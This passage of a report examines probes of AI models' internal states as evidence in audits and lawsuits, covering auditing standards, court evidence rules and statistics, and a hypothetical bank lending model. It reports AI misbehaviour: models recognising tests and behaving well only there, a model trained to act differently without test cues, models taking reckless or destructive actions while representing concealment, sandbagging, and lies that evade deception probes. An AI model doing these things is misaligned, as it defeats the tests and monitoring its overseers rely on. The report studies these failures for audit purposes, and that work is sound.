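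### Probes for awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its honest answers in that test are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for such recognition in Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They trained probes on six datasets and kept the best layer for each, which gave AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829. For their main experiments, they chose a probe with an AUROC of 0.816, trained on "yes" and "no" answers to questions about being tested.

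A control probe trained on "yes" and "no" without any question scored 0.682, so more than half of the main probe's improvement over chance may be unrelated to testing. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the layers using the same data they used to calculate these scores, which tends to inflate the scores.

They then applied the probe to prompts from four deception tests. It classified all of the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94% of the sandbagging prompts, 81% of the role-play prompts and 37% of those in a fourth set. The first three sets come from the same kinds of scenario in which the Apollo probe did well, and both studies used the same model. If Llama recognised those scenarios as artificial, the Apollo results may be weak evidence about deception that a model takes to be real. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that prompts classified as tests often had more structured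 formatting, and Devbunova's later experiments showed how easily such a probe can respond to a prompt's format rather than its purpose.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that the signal depends more on context and less on format in larger models. It measures the signal's strength as the distance between the AUROC and 0.5, in either direction. A probe with an AUROC of 0.2 therefore scores the same as one with 0.8, although it usually ranks tests and real use in the wrong order, so an auditor should ask for the original AUROC.

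### What behavioural tests cannot distinguish

The main argument for looking inside a model is that two very different models can behave identically in every test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a simple example of two agents crossing a grid that contains lava. One always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails but otherwise takes a risky shortcut. The two behave alike in all 1,000 test layouts, which all have blue guardrails. Half of the layouts in actual use have no guardrails, and there the second agent takes the shortcut.

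Santos-Grueiro's proof makes three assumptions. The tests cover a finite set of situations, models can respond to signs that they are in a test, and two models act identically in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. If $\theta$ and $\theta'$ stand for the two models, every possible set of test results $D$ is equally likely from either of them:

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

Therefore, no analysis of the results can show which model produced them. The proof depends mostly on the third assumption, and it doesn't show that such models are common. But Santos-Grueiro showed that they are possible by training a small Llama model to comply when its prompt contained explicit signs of a test and to behave differently without them.

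Making tests harder to recognise would limit how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let $I$ be the information, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), that the model's observations give about whether it is in a test. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any kind of action can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. With $I = 0.005$, the largest possible difference is 10 percentage points. But a near-chance score from a test-awareness probe doesn't establish that $I$ is small, because a better classifier might still find the information.

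Internal evidence could help because a model that behaves well only in tests has to respond to some sign of the test. That response might be visible in its activations even when its outputs are perfect. Researchers could also suppress the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. However, Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that any internal feature corresponds to robust alignment.

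A deception probe that never goes off is much weaker evidence than one that does, because an alarm can at least lead investigators to a particular answer they can examine. The lack of an alarm shows only that one learned pattern did not appear at one layer on the tested inputs. The sandbagging probe described earlier scored close to chance when the model's text did not state what it was doing, and the Apollo probe missed most lies by models trained to deny a hidden belief. Santos-Grueiro's argument also applies to the probe's scores, since two models could produce identical scores in every test and differ elsewhere.

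### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers use internal evidence partly to interpret behaviour they have already seen. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware, as it takes these actions, that they are transgressive. According to *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the card for the earlier Mythos Preview, analyses of that model found internal representations of rule violation and concealment during such actions, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Whether this amounts to awareness depends on how accurately researchers have labelled those representations.

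Anthropic also looks for unspoken recognition of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same outside summary, puts the rate at about 29% of transcripts in the main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview. The card itself has a section on inhibiting the internal representations of what Anthropic calls evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves more when researchers inhibit these representations, its good results depended partly on recognising the test.

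In a 9 September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI said that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It advised reading the test results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limitations of its monitoring. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's responses when the model used a high level of reasoning.

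Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, described earlier, check users' requests and not whether Gemini is honest.

OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's staff use it, and it also monitors what its models do and the reasoning they write. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before making the model available in its internal agentic tools. The team involved included interpretability researchers, so evidence from the model's internals could influence that decision through the team's judgement, though not necessarily through a required score. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

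## How auditors weigh internal evidence

Developers write their own system cards, and the bank's staff ran their own probe. An outside auditor has to decide how much weight to give such evidence. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's accounts, and their rules for judging evidence also work for a probe's score.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the main international rules, including ISA 500, which covers evidence in audits of financial statements. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, publishes a national version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023). The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers other assurance work, but not expert testimony in court. This work could include checking a bank's claim that its lending model ignores race. An AI auditor who isn't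 an accountant can choose to follow ISAE 3000.

Both standards require "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on how relevant and reliable it is. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is high and less when the evidence is good, but more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

The quantity of evidence from a probe is the number of independent cases. The bank's 2,000 applications under 40 names therefore do not count as 2,000 pieces of evidence, and probes on 40 neighbouring layers do not count as 40.

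Relevance depends partly on what ISA 500 calls the direction of testing. An auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts to suppliers can check the debts recorded in its books. If the auditor suspects understatement, they have to look at unpaid invoices and later payments instead, because the missing debts aren't in the books.

The bank's two scores differ in the same way. The 96% is relevant to whether the activations contain information about race. The 51% from the altered model is much less relevant to whether its activations contain none, since one linear probe can miss such information. ISA 500 also notes that evidence that a company's inventory exists is no substitute for evidence of its value. Similarly, an auditor who has evidence that race can be decoded from the activations still needs separate evidence that the model uses it.

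Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original document rather than a copy. A percentage on the bank's slide is therefore weak evidence. The saved activations, labels and code are better, and a probe that the auditor trains is better still. These rules have exceptions. For example, an independent source may not know the subject. ISA 500 also warns that people may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, which is similar to evaluation awareness in AI models.

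The rules for financial audits may soon become stricter. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500, with comments due by 15 December. It aims to have a final version in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026). Australia's standards board, the AUASB, summarises the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Auditors now have to consider the relevance and reliability of information; under the revision they would have to evaluate both. They could judge reliability by accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Information would become audit evidence only once an auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so the bank's 96% would not yet be evidence when it reached the auditor.

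### Evidence the developer selects

Completeness matters because a company can mislead an auditor with correct numbers. Suppose the bank's altered model still encodes race, but any one test has a 30% chance of missing it and giving a low score. If the bank plans one test and reports the result, the auditor has a 30% chance of seeing a misleading low score. If it runs five independent tests and reports only the lowest, the chance is

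$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

A model without any information about race would almost always produce a low score too, so the selected score hardly helps the auditor tell it apart from a model that has this information.

The auditor should ask for a record of every probe the bank trained, including the layers, names and settings it rejected. If the bank refused to supply the record, the auditor could count the refusal as evidence too. Under ISA 500, an auditor who relies on a company's own information must check that it is accurate, complete and detailed enough. If the bank hired a consultant to run the probe, the auditor would still have to assess the consultant's competence and objectivity, so hiring one would not make the bank's evidence independent.

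Auditors can also have reasons to please the company that pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also recommends that auditors choose their own measurements. An auditor who only checks the bank's arithmetic might confirm the 96% without asking whether a probe was the right test.

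### The access an auditor needs

The best check is to repeat the bank's work, which auditors call reperformance. An auditor needs the same version of the model, the test applications and their labels, the code, and a way to read the model's activations to repeat the probe. The auditor must also be able to change those activations to repeat the race swap.

In 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models rarely had such access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe four kinds:

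- Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, which may include activations.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and lets auditors train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's development and use, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

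They argue that black-box tests can miss rare failures, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They also describe a compromise in which auditors can run any computation on a model but cannot copy its weights. This access would be enough for every test of the bank's model and would leave the bank in control of the weights.

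Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an audit needs at least black-box access. Outputs are concrete evidence of how the system would behave in practice, and relying on them avoids some of the risks of deeper access. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor can measure a bank's approval rates from outputs alone, but if the bank offers a probe's score as evidence, the auditor needs enough access to check that score.

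The bank may not have this access. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which largely restricts them to models whose weights are public. If the bank rents a closed model over the internet, only the model's developer can run the probe, and the bank has to take the score on trust as well.

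Brundage, Casper and colleagues have since proposed four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The last column of the table shows how these levels apply to a probe's score.

| Level | Access and duration | What an auditor could do with a probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model and a few internal documents; usually weeks | Mostly take it on trust |
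| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews; months | Repeat it, if it is in the sample of tests the auditor reruns |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models; years | Design and run new probes and interventions |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of models, hardware and staff | Rule out significant deception by the developer |

In January 2026 they described level 1 as the best current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. So an outside auditor probably could not have checked a developer's probe for most leading closed models.

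The term "grey-box access" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. For Casper and colleagues, it can include access to activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but not to the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could read and change.

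The auditor also has to know which model the score describes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider can update a model without telling anyone, leaving outsiders unable to reproduce earlier results. They consider it an unsolved problem for investigators with only black-box access to prove which version produced an output. Someone who holds the weights can record a hash, a short code that changes if the weights do. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For the bank, an update to the model should cancel the finding until the auditor has repeated the tests.

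### When the auditor is a language model

Access to internal evidence doesn't guarantee that an auditor will use it well. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, a July 2026 study, tested this with the language model Qwen 2.5 7B as the auditor. In each of 60 cases, the model read a passage from an AI law or policy and wrote a report on what the passage required, citing the passage and a package of evidence. The researcher varied only the evidence.

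Ordinary evidence consisted of key sentences from the passage, with notes. Internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, and included readable labels for its active features, words its middle layers pointed towards, and the effects of steering it. In some reports, the internal evidence secretly came from a different case.

Reports with internal evidence cited 10.1 entries on average, against 3.9 for those with ordinary evidence. There was more to cite, since the average package contained 19.7 entries instead of 3.3. But reports with internal evidence from the wrong case still cited 9.7 entries. Human reviewers compared the reports with summaries they had written beforehand and scored them from 1 to 5, where higher is better except for misuse.

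| Evidence | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case, 39 were largely correct but misused the evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that it was weak. The auditor could still be right because it also had the passage. A person who checked only the conclusions would have approved many reports whose internal evidence was irrelevant.

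The misuse score of 5.00 is less surprising than it looks, because any internal entry these reports relied on was irrelevant by design. It matters more that the auditor kept citing such entries and rarely warned about them. The auditor also preferred evidence that was easy to read. When given the correct internal evidence, it cited 93% of the feature labels but only 3% of the steering results, although steering comes closer to showing whether a model uses a concept.

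Adding internal evidence to ordinary evidence made the reports slightly more useful, but the combined packages were also the largest, so the improvement may have come simply from having more evidence. The study included no human auditors or probe scores, and newer models might notice more mismatches. An audit firm could still usefully copy the study's control by giving its language model a probe report on a different bank's model. If the finding stayed the same, the original probe report had contributed nothing to it.

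On 11 November 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published the first of four guides on quality management for AI tools in audits, according to *International News* (2026) from ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body.

### Whether a second analyst would agree

Reperformance is a fair test only if competent analysts would reach the same result. In Mahale's August 2026 study, 73.2% of pairs of circuit analyses disagreed. The analyses varied in seven ways, including the search method, how they disabled a connection, the evaluation metric and the prompt wording. Mahale fixed the plan before the main run.

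The evidence is against the circuits being different descriptions of one mechanism, which would have made their disagreement matter less. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections. Two circuits' predictions of which examples the model would get right also matched hardly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The circuits did contain some information, since among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits.

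Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a company may file such a statement. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs all the combinations and finds the share that produce the most common statement, $\pi^*$. It may file that statement if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement that the regulator tolerates. Even with a tolerance of 20%, the rule requires 80% agreement, and the most common statement had 41.1%. A simpler statement with only two possible versions reached 72.9%, which also fails. These shares leave out the 52.3% of analyses that found no acceptable circuit. If those counted as disagreement, the 41.1% would fall to about 20%.

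The 73.2% is not an estimate for probes, because circuit discovery chooses among 32,491 connections, whereas a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given set of activations and labels. Two analysts with the same data and settings should therefore get the same probe. They may still choose different layers, tokens, names or types of probe, so the rule can be useful for probes too. Suppose the bank runs 24 analyses, covering every combination of three layers, two tokens, two types of probe and two sets of new names. If 22 of them put the accuracy above 60%, agreement is 92%. The claim that a probe can predict race with over 60% accuracy on new names then passes at a tolerance of 10% but fails at 5%.

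Agreement among probes doesn't make a statement true or relevant. For example, after LEACE, 24 linear probes could all score about 50% while a neural network still recovered race. A company could also fill its list of settings with similar ones that favour its preferred answer, so the auditor should help write the list.

### An audit entry for the mortgage model

An auditor's entry for the bank's original model could look like this. The figures are invented, and group A has the higher approval rate.

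| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model uses race when it decides on mortgage applications |
| Model version | Version 3.2; its hash matched the version in use on 1 December 2026 |
| Layer | Probe at layer 20 of 40, last token, fixed before testing; race swap at every layer |
| Data | 2,000 invented applications under 40 names, 1,000 for each group |
| Controls | On familiar names, the probe scored 96% for race and 94% for random labels, so the auditor disregarded the 96%. On new names, a probe on an untrained network scored 52% |
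| Transfer | 78% on new names; 74% on applications by an outside team |
| Intervention | Swapping the race direction in group B's applications added 30 approvals; swapping name rarity added 1, and a random direction removed 1 |
| Decision rates | 60% for group A and 57% for group B, a ratio of 0.95. Group A names on group B's applications added 28 approvals; other group B names added 2 |
| Error margin (95%) | Probe on new names: 9 points either way. Race swap: 10 to 50 added approvals. Group A names: 8 to 48 |
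| Limits | No real applicants; only 40 names; no test that separates race from social class; not valid after an update |
| Conclusion | On these applications, version 3.2 approved about 3 in 100 fewer of group B's applications because of something the names convey. Swapping the race direction had an effect of similar size |

The conclusion depends mainly on the name changes and the race swap. The probe matters less because its 78% accuracy on new names shows only that the direction the auditor swapped reflects something the names in each group share. The entry does not establish whether the bank broke the law.

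A finding can be badly worded even when the tests are good. The table shows three such findings beside ones that the evidence could support.

| Badly worded | Supportable |
|---|---|
| "A 96% accurate probe proves that the model discriminates by race." | "On 1,000 invented applications, replacing group B names with group A names added 28 approvals (95% interval 8 to 48). We did not test real applicants." |
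| "The probe scored 51%, so the altered model is free of racial bias." | "One linear probe at layer 20 could not predict race reliably. We did not test stronger classifiers or compare approval rates." |
| "The deception probe found nothing, so the model is honest." | "The probe flagged none of 5,000 test answers. It has missed most lies by models trained to hide a belief." |

ISAE 3000 warns against vague phrases such as "in substantial compliance" and against summaries that overstate the work. It distinguishes reasonable assurance, in which the auditor gives a positive opinion, from limited assurance, which involves less work. A limited-assurance report typically concludes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a breach. An auditor who relied on the 51% could truthfully write this about a biased model. The standard calls for a limited-assurance report to describe the auditor's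 procedures and their limits in more detail, so that readers can judge whether those procedures could have found a problem.

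## How courts treat statistics and measurements of internal states

If rejected applicants sue the bank, a judge decides whether the jury may hear the probe's score, and the jury then decides what it proves. No well-known court decision addresses either question for probes. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes three years of work on AI by the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts, and mentions no ruling on a probe. But courts have ruled on earlier attempts to read people's internal states and on many statistical claims of discrimination.

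### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The side that offers an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge to decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

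The words "more likely than not" date from a 2023 amendment. Before then, as Furman explains, many courts left these requirements for the jury to weigh instead of enforcing them. The amendment also reworded the fourth requirement to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. An expert who correctly measured the probe's 96% accuracy but told the jury that the model discriminates could fail that requirement.

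Courts start judging reliability with five questions that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The answers for the bank's original probe depend on what the bank's expert wants to prove with it.

| Daubert question | To prove that the activations contain information about race | To prove that the model discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, on names the probe had not seen | No; changing names or swapping the race direction would test this |
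| What is its error rate? | 22% on new names, give or take 9 points | Unknown |
| Do standards control its use? | Few; analysts choose the layer, the tokens and the names | None |
| Have other experts reviewed it? | Yes, in many published studies | Yes, and several published studies warn against the inference |
| Do experts in the field accept it? | Widely | No; Barez and colleagues list inferring reliance from a probe among inappropriate uses |

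In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the reliability requirement applies to every kind of expert, but that judges may choose which of the five questions suit the case.

### Fit

The differences between the table's columns come from what *Daubert* calls fit. A method must be valid for the question in dispute, and validity for one purpose does not establish validity for another. In the Court's example, an astronomer's knowledge of the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless other evidence linked the moon to such behaviour. The bank's probe likewise needs other evidence to link information about race to the model's decisions.

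A federal appeals court reconsidered the drug case in 1995 and decided it partly on fit. The families had to prove that the drug had probably caused the defects, not just that it could. Suppose 1 baby in 1,000 has a defect without the drug, and 1.5 in 1,000 with it. Of every three affected babies whose mothers took the drug, two would have been affected anyway, so the drug probably did not cause any particular baby's defect. The court required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, and it excluded experts who would say only that the drug could cause defects.

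Evidence that a model can respond to race has the same weakness when the dispute is about whether it did respond to race. Tripathy and Buckmann reversed a model's mortgage approvals by steering its activations with up to 40 times the average difference that a change of name produced. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on exposure to industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that developed tumours after massive injected doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony because the gap between such data and their opinion was too great. A bank could make the same objection to extreme steering. The objection would be much weaker against the race swap described earlier, which changed the activations only as much as a real application might.

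A probe's score is relevant to some disputes. Suppose the bank removes names from its applications and tells customers that the model cannot detect their race. A probe that predicts race from the remaining information with 78% accuracy would directly contradict that statement. The 51% accuracy measured on the altered model would be only weak support for it.

Even if the evidence fits, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude it when the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Jurors who hear about a "96% accurate race probe" could easily and wrongly conclude there is a 96% chance of discrimination.

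### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but the evidence committee worried about AI output that reaches a court without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who pressed the button on a facial recognition system but does not know how it works.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which its parent body, the Standing Committee, approved for public comment in June 2025. The draft would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. For example, a bank could not have avoided those requirements by having a branch manager read out a score from a compliance dashboard. Rule 707 would not have applied to an expert's testimony about a probe, which Rule 702 already covered.

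The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, arguing that AI output often works like expert testimony and should be as reliable. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the draft rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence.

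Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the new rule addressed speculative needs. One witness searched for a case in which someone offered a generative AI model's conclusions without an expert, and found none (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

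On 7 May 2026 the committee revised its draft of Rule 707. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated", and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee decided not to publish this version for comment until technology and legal experts had examined it. After the Standing Committee's June meeting, U.S. Courts (2026) listed Rule 707 only as under continued consideration.

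The evidence committee scheduled its autumn meeting for October in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for that month on whether Rule 707 was needed at all. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that changes to the evidence rules were still under consideration. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that even if the committees revive Rule 707, it could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

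The revised draft's explanatory note has no legal force, but it lists questions that a judge could also ask about a probe under Rule 702. These include whether the training data represented the people in the case, whether anyone validated the method in similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access to the system. Under the note's approach, judges would reject most AI output that nobody can explain, unless an expert can describe the training and show, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low.

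A linear probe's calculation is easy to explain because it only adds up weighted activations, but it is harder to explain what the total represents. Validation would help with that, but a low error rate in identifying applicants' race would not show how often the probe errs in detecting discrimination.

### Blood pressure, polygraphs and brain scans

The closest precedents for a deception probe are cases about lie detectors. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder offered the results of a test based on his systolic blood pressure. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes a conscious effort that raises blood pressure. The trial judge refused to admit the results or to let an expert repeat the test in front of the jury. The appeals court agreed because the method had not yet gained general acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

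*Daubert* ended the use of general acceptance as the sole test for admitting scientific evidence in federal courts, but courts in New York and California still use versions of the general acceptance test. In those states, an expert who infers discrimination from a probe's accuracy would face the problem in the table's last row.

*United States v. Scheffer* (1998) concerned an airman whose urine tested positive for methamphetamine. A polygraph examiner had found no sign of deception when the airman denied using drugs, but Military Rule of Evidence 707 banned all polygraph evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because experts did not agree that polygraphs were reliable. Some laboratory studies put the accuracy of a common technique at about 87%, while critics said field studies showed it to be little better than chance. Four of the nine justices added that judging whether a witness is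 truthful is the jury's job, but the others did not join that part.

In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist accused of healthcare fraud offered functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood flow in the brain, as evidence that he had not meant to cheat. His expert claimed to have identified the brain regions that are more active when people lie. The first scan supported the psychologist's account of one set of bills, but the second suggested that he was lying about another. The expert blamed fatigue, scanned him again and got a favourable result.

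The trial judge excluded the scans, and the appeals court agreed. The expert cited studies that reported accuracy between 86% and 97%, but these mostly involved volunteers who were told to lie, such as about a mock theft. Nobody knew the error rate for people with a lot to lose. The psychologist was also older than the people in the studies and was asked about events from years earlier. The extra scan departed from the expert's own procedure.

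The judge also relied on Rule 403 because the defence had run the scans without telling the prosecution. The psychologist risked nothing by taking them, since he could have kept a bad result to himself. In addition, the expert could say only that the answers were truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true.

### How far the analogy holds

Researchers usually train and test deception probes on models told to lie, and accuracy can drop sharply on other lies, as Cooney and colleagues found with models trained to deny a hidden belief. This is the main weakness that the court found in *Semrau*. A bank that tests its model privately and publishes only the best result is in much the same position as the psychologist in that case, who had repeated scans.

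The analogy fails in one way that favours probes, because an expert can copy a model. The other side's expert can rerun the same version on the same inputs and read the same activations. Earlier tests do not affect the copy, and both sides can try thousands of new inputs. They can therefore measure a race probe's error rate on the model in dispute, whereas the *Semrau* court had to rely on studies of other people.

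Experts can also rerun a model's decision. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death for killing a White police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia. It found that defendants charged with killing White victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black victims. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but held that it did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case. Nobody could rerun his trial with a victim of another race, but an expert can give a bank's model a rejected applicant's application under different names. If the model's answers vary, the expert can repeat the test many times. If the model consistently approves the application under names associated with another group, the applicant has evidence about her own case.

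Copying a model lets experts rerun a test, but it doesn't reveal whether a false statement was deliberate, so a deception probe's error rate can remain unknown however often they repeat the test. A developer can also train a model until a particular probe fails, which is probably more effective than anything a person can do to beat a polygraph. Models may differ too much for studies of one to apply to another, whereas people are at least physically similar.

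A copy can also be made only if someone kept the version of the model that made the decision. U.S. Courts reports that the committee on civil procedure has dropped a proposal about the loss of algorithmic evidence. The general rules on preserving electronic records therefore apply, and rejected applicants should ask the bank early to keep the model, its settings and its logs.

### Counting standard deviations

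Courts have decades of experience with statistical evidence about outcomes. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a prisoner in Texas argued that his county had kept Mexican Americans off grand juries, the panels that decide whether to charge someone. They made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. If the county had chosen people without regard to ethnicity, about 688 would have been Mexican American, with a standard deviation of

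$$\sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 12$$

The shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court noted that, in large samples, a difference of more than two or three would make a social scientist doubt that chance was the cause.

For the bank, the equivalent calculation compares two approval rates:

$$z = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

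Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the approval rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the approval rate for both groups combined. Suppose 500 real people from each group apply, and the model approves 60% of one group and 57% of the other. The combined rate is 58.5%, the denominator is about 3.1 percentage points, and $z$ is about 1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. With rates of 60% and 42%, $z$ is about 5.7, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 10 million.

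| Approval rates | Applicants per group | Impact ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 57% | 500 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 60% and 57% | 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 |
| 60% and 42% | 50 | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| 60% and 42% | 500 | 0.70 | 5.7 |

For a given gap, the number of standard deviations grows with the number of applicants, while the impact ratio does not. A large lender can have a statistically significant gap that is too small to matter much, and a small lender can have a serious gap that chance might explain. A result of 1 standard deviation doesn't show that the bank treats the groups equally. With 500 applicants per group, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a true gap of 9 points would also fit the data.

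The probe's score can produce a much larger number of standard deviations. If the probe correctly identifies the racial group of 960 of these 1,000 applicants, its score is about 29 standard deviations above chance, the same as in *Castaneda*, because guessing would get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. This result rejects the hypothesis that the probe's predictions are unrelated to race, but the applicants have to reject the hypothesis that the bank's approvals are unrelated to race. The probe could score this high even if the bank approved both groups at the same rate.

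In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the strength of the statistical evidence depended on which area's teachers were used for comparison. The district, near St Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were Black. With the city included, 15.4% of the area's teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, 5.7% were Black, so the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on which comparison was right. It also said that large statistical disparities can, in a proper case, be enough by themselves to establish an initial case of discrimination, which the employer must then answer.

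In a lending case, the equivalent dispute is about which applicants count as similar. The bank might attribute a gap between approval rates of 60% and 42% to differences in income or existing debt. The applicants' expert could then compare approval rates among people with similar finances.

### Proving the cause

A plaintiff who shows a significant gap in outcomes must still show what caused it. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a non-profit sued a state agency, arguing that the way it distributed tax credits for low-income housing kept Black tenants out of White suburbs. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where less than 10% of residents were White, and for 37.4% of those in areas where at least 90% were.

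The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims over housing but required "robust causality". A claim that relies on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff can't identify a policy of the defendant's that caused it. When the case returned to the trial court, the organisation that had sued lost because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

Rejected applicants could identify the bank's use of its model as the policy they are challenging. They would still have to show that the model caused the gap, rather than, for example, loan officers who overruled it. Comparing the model's recommendations with the final decisions would help show this, but a probe's accuracy would not.

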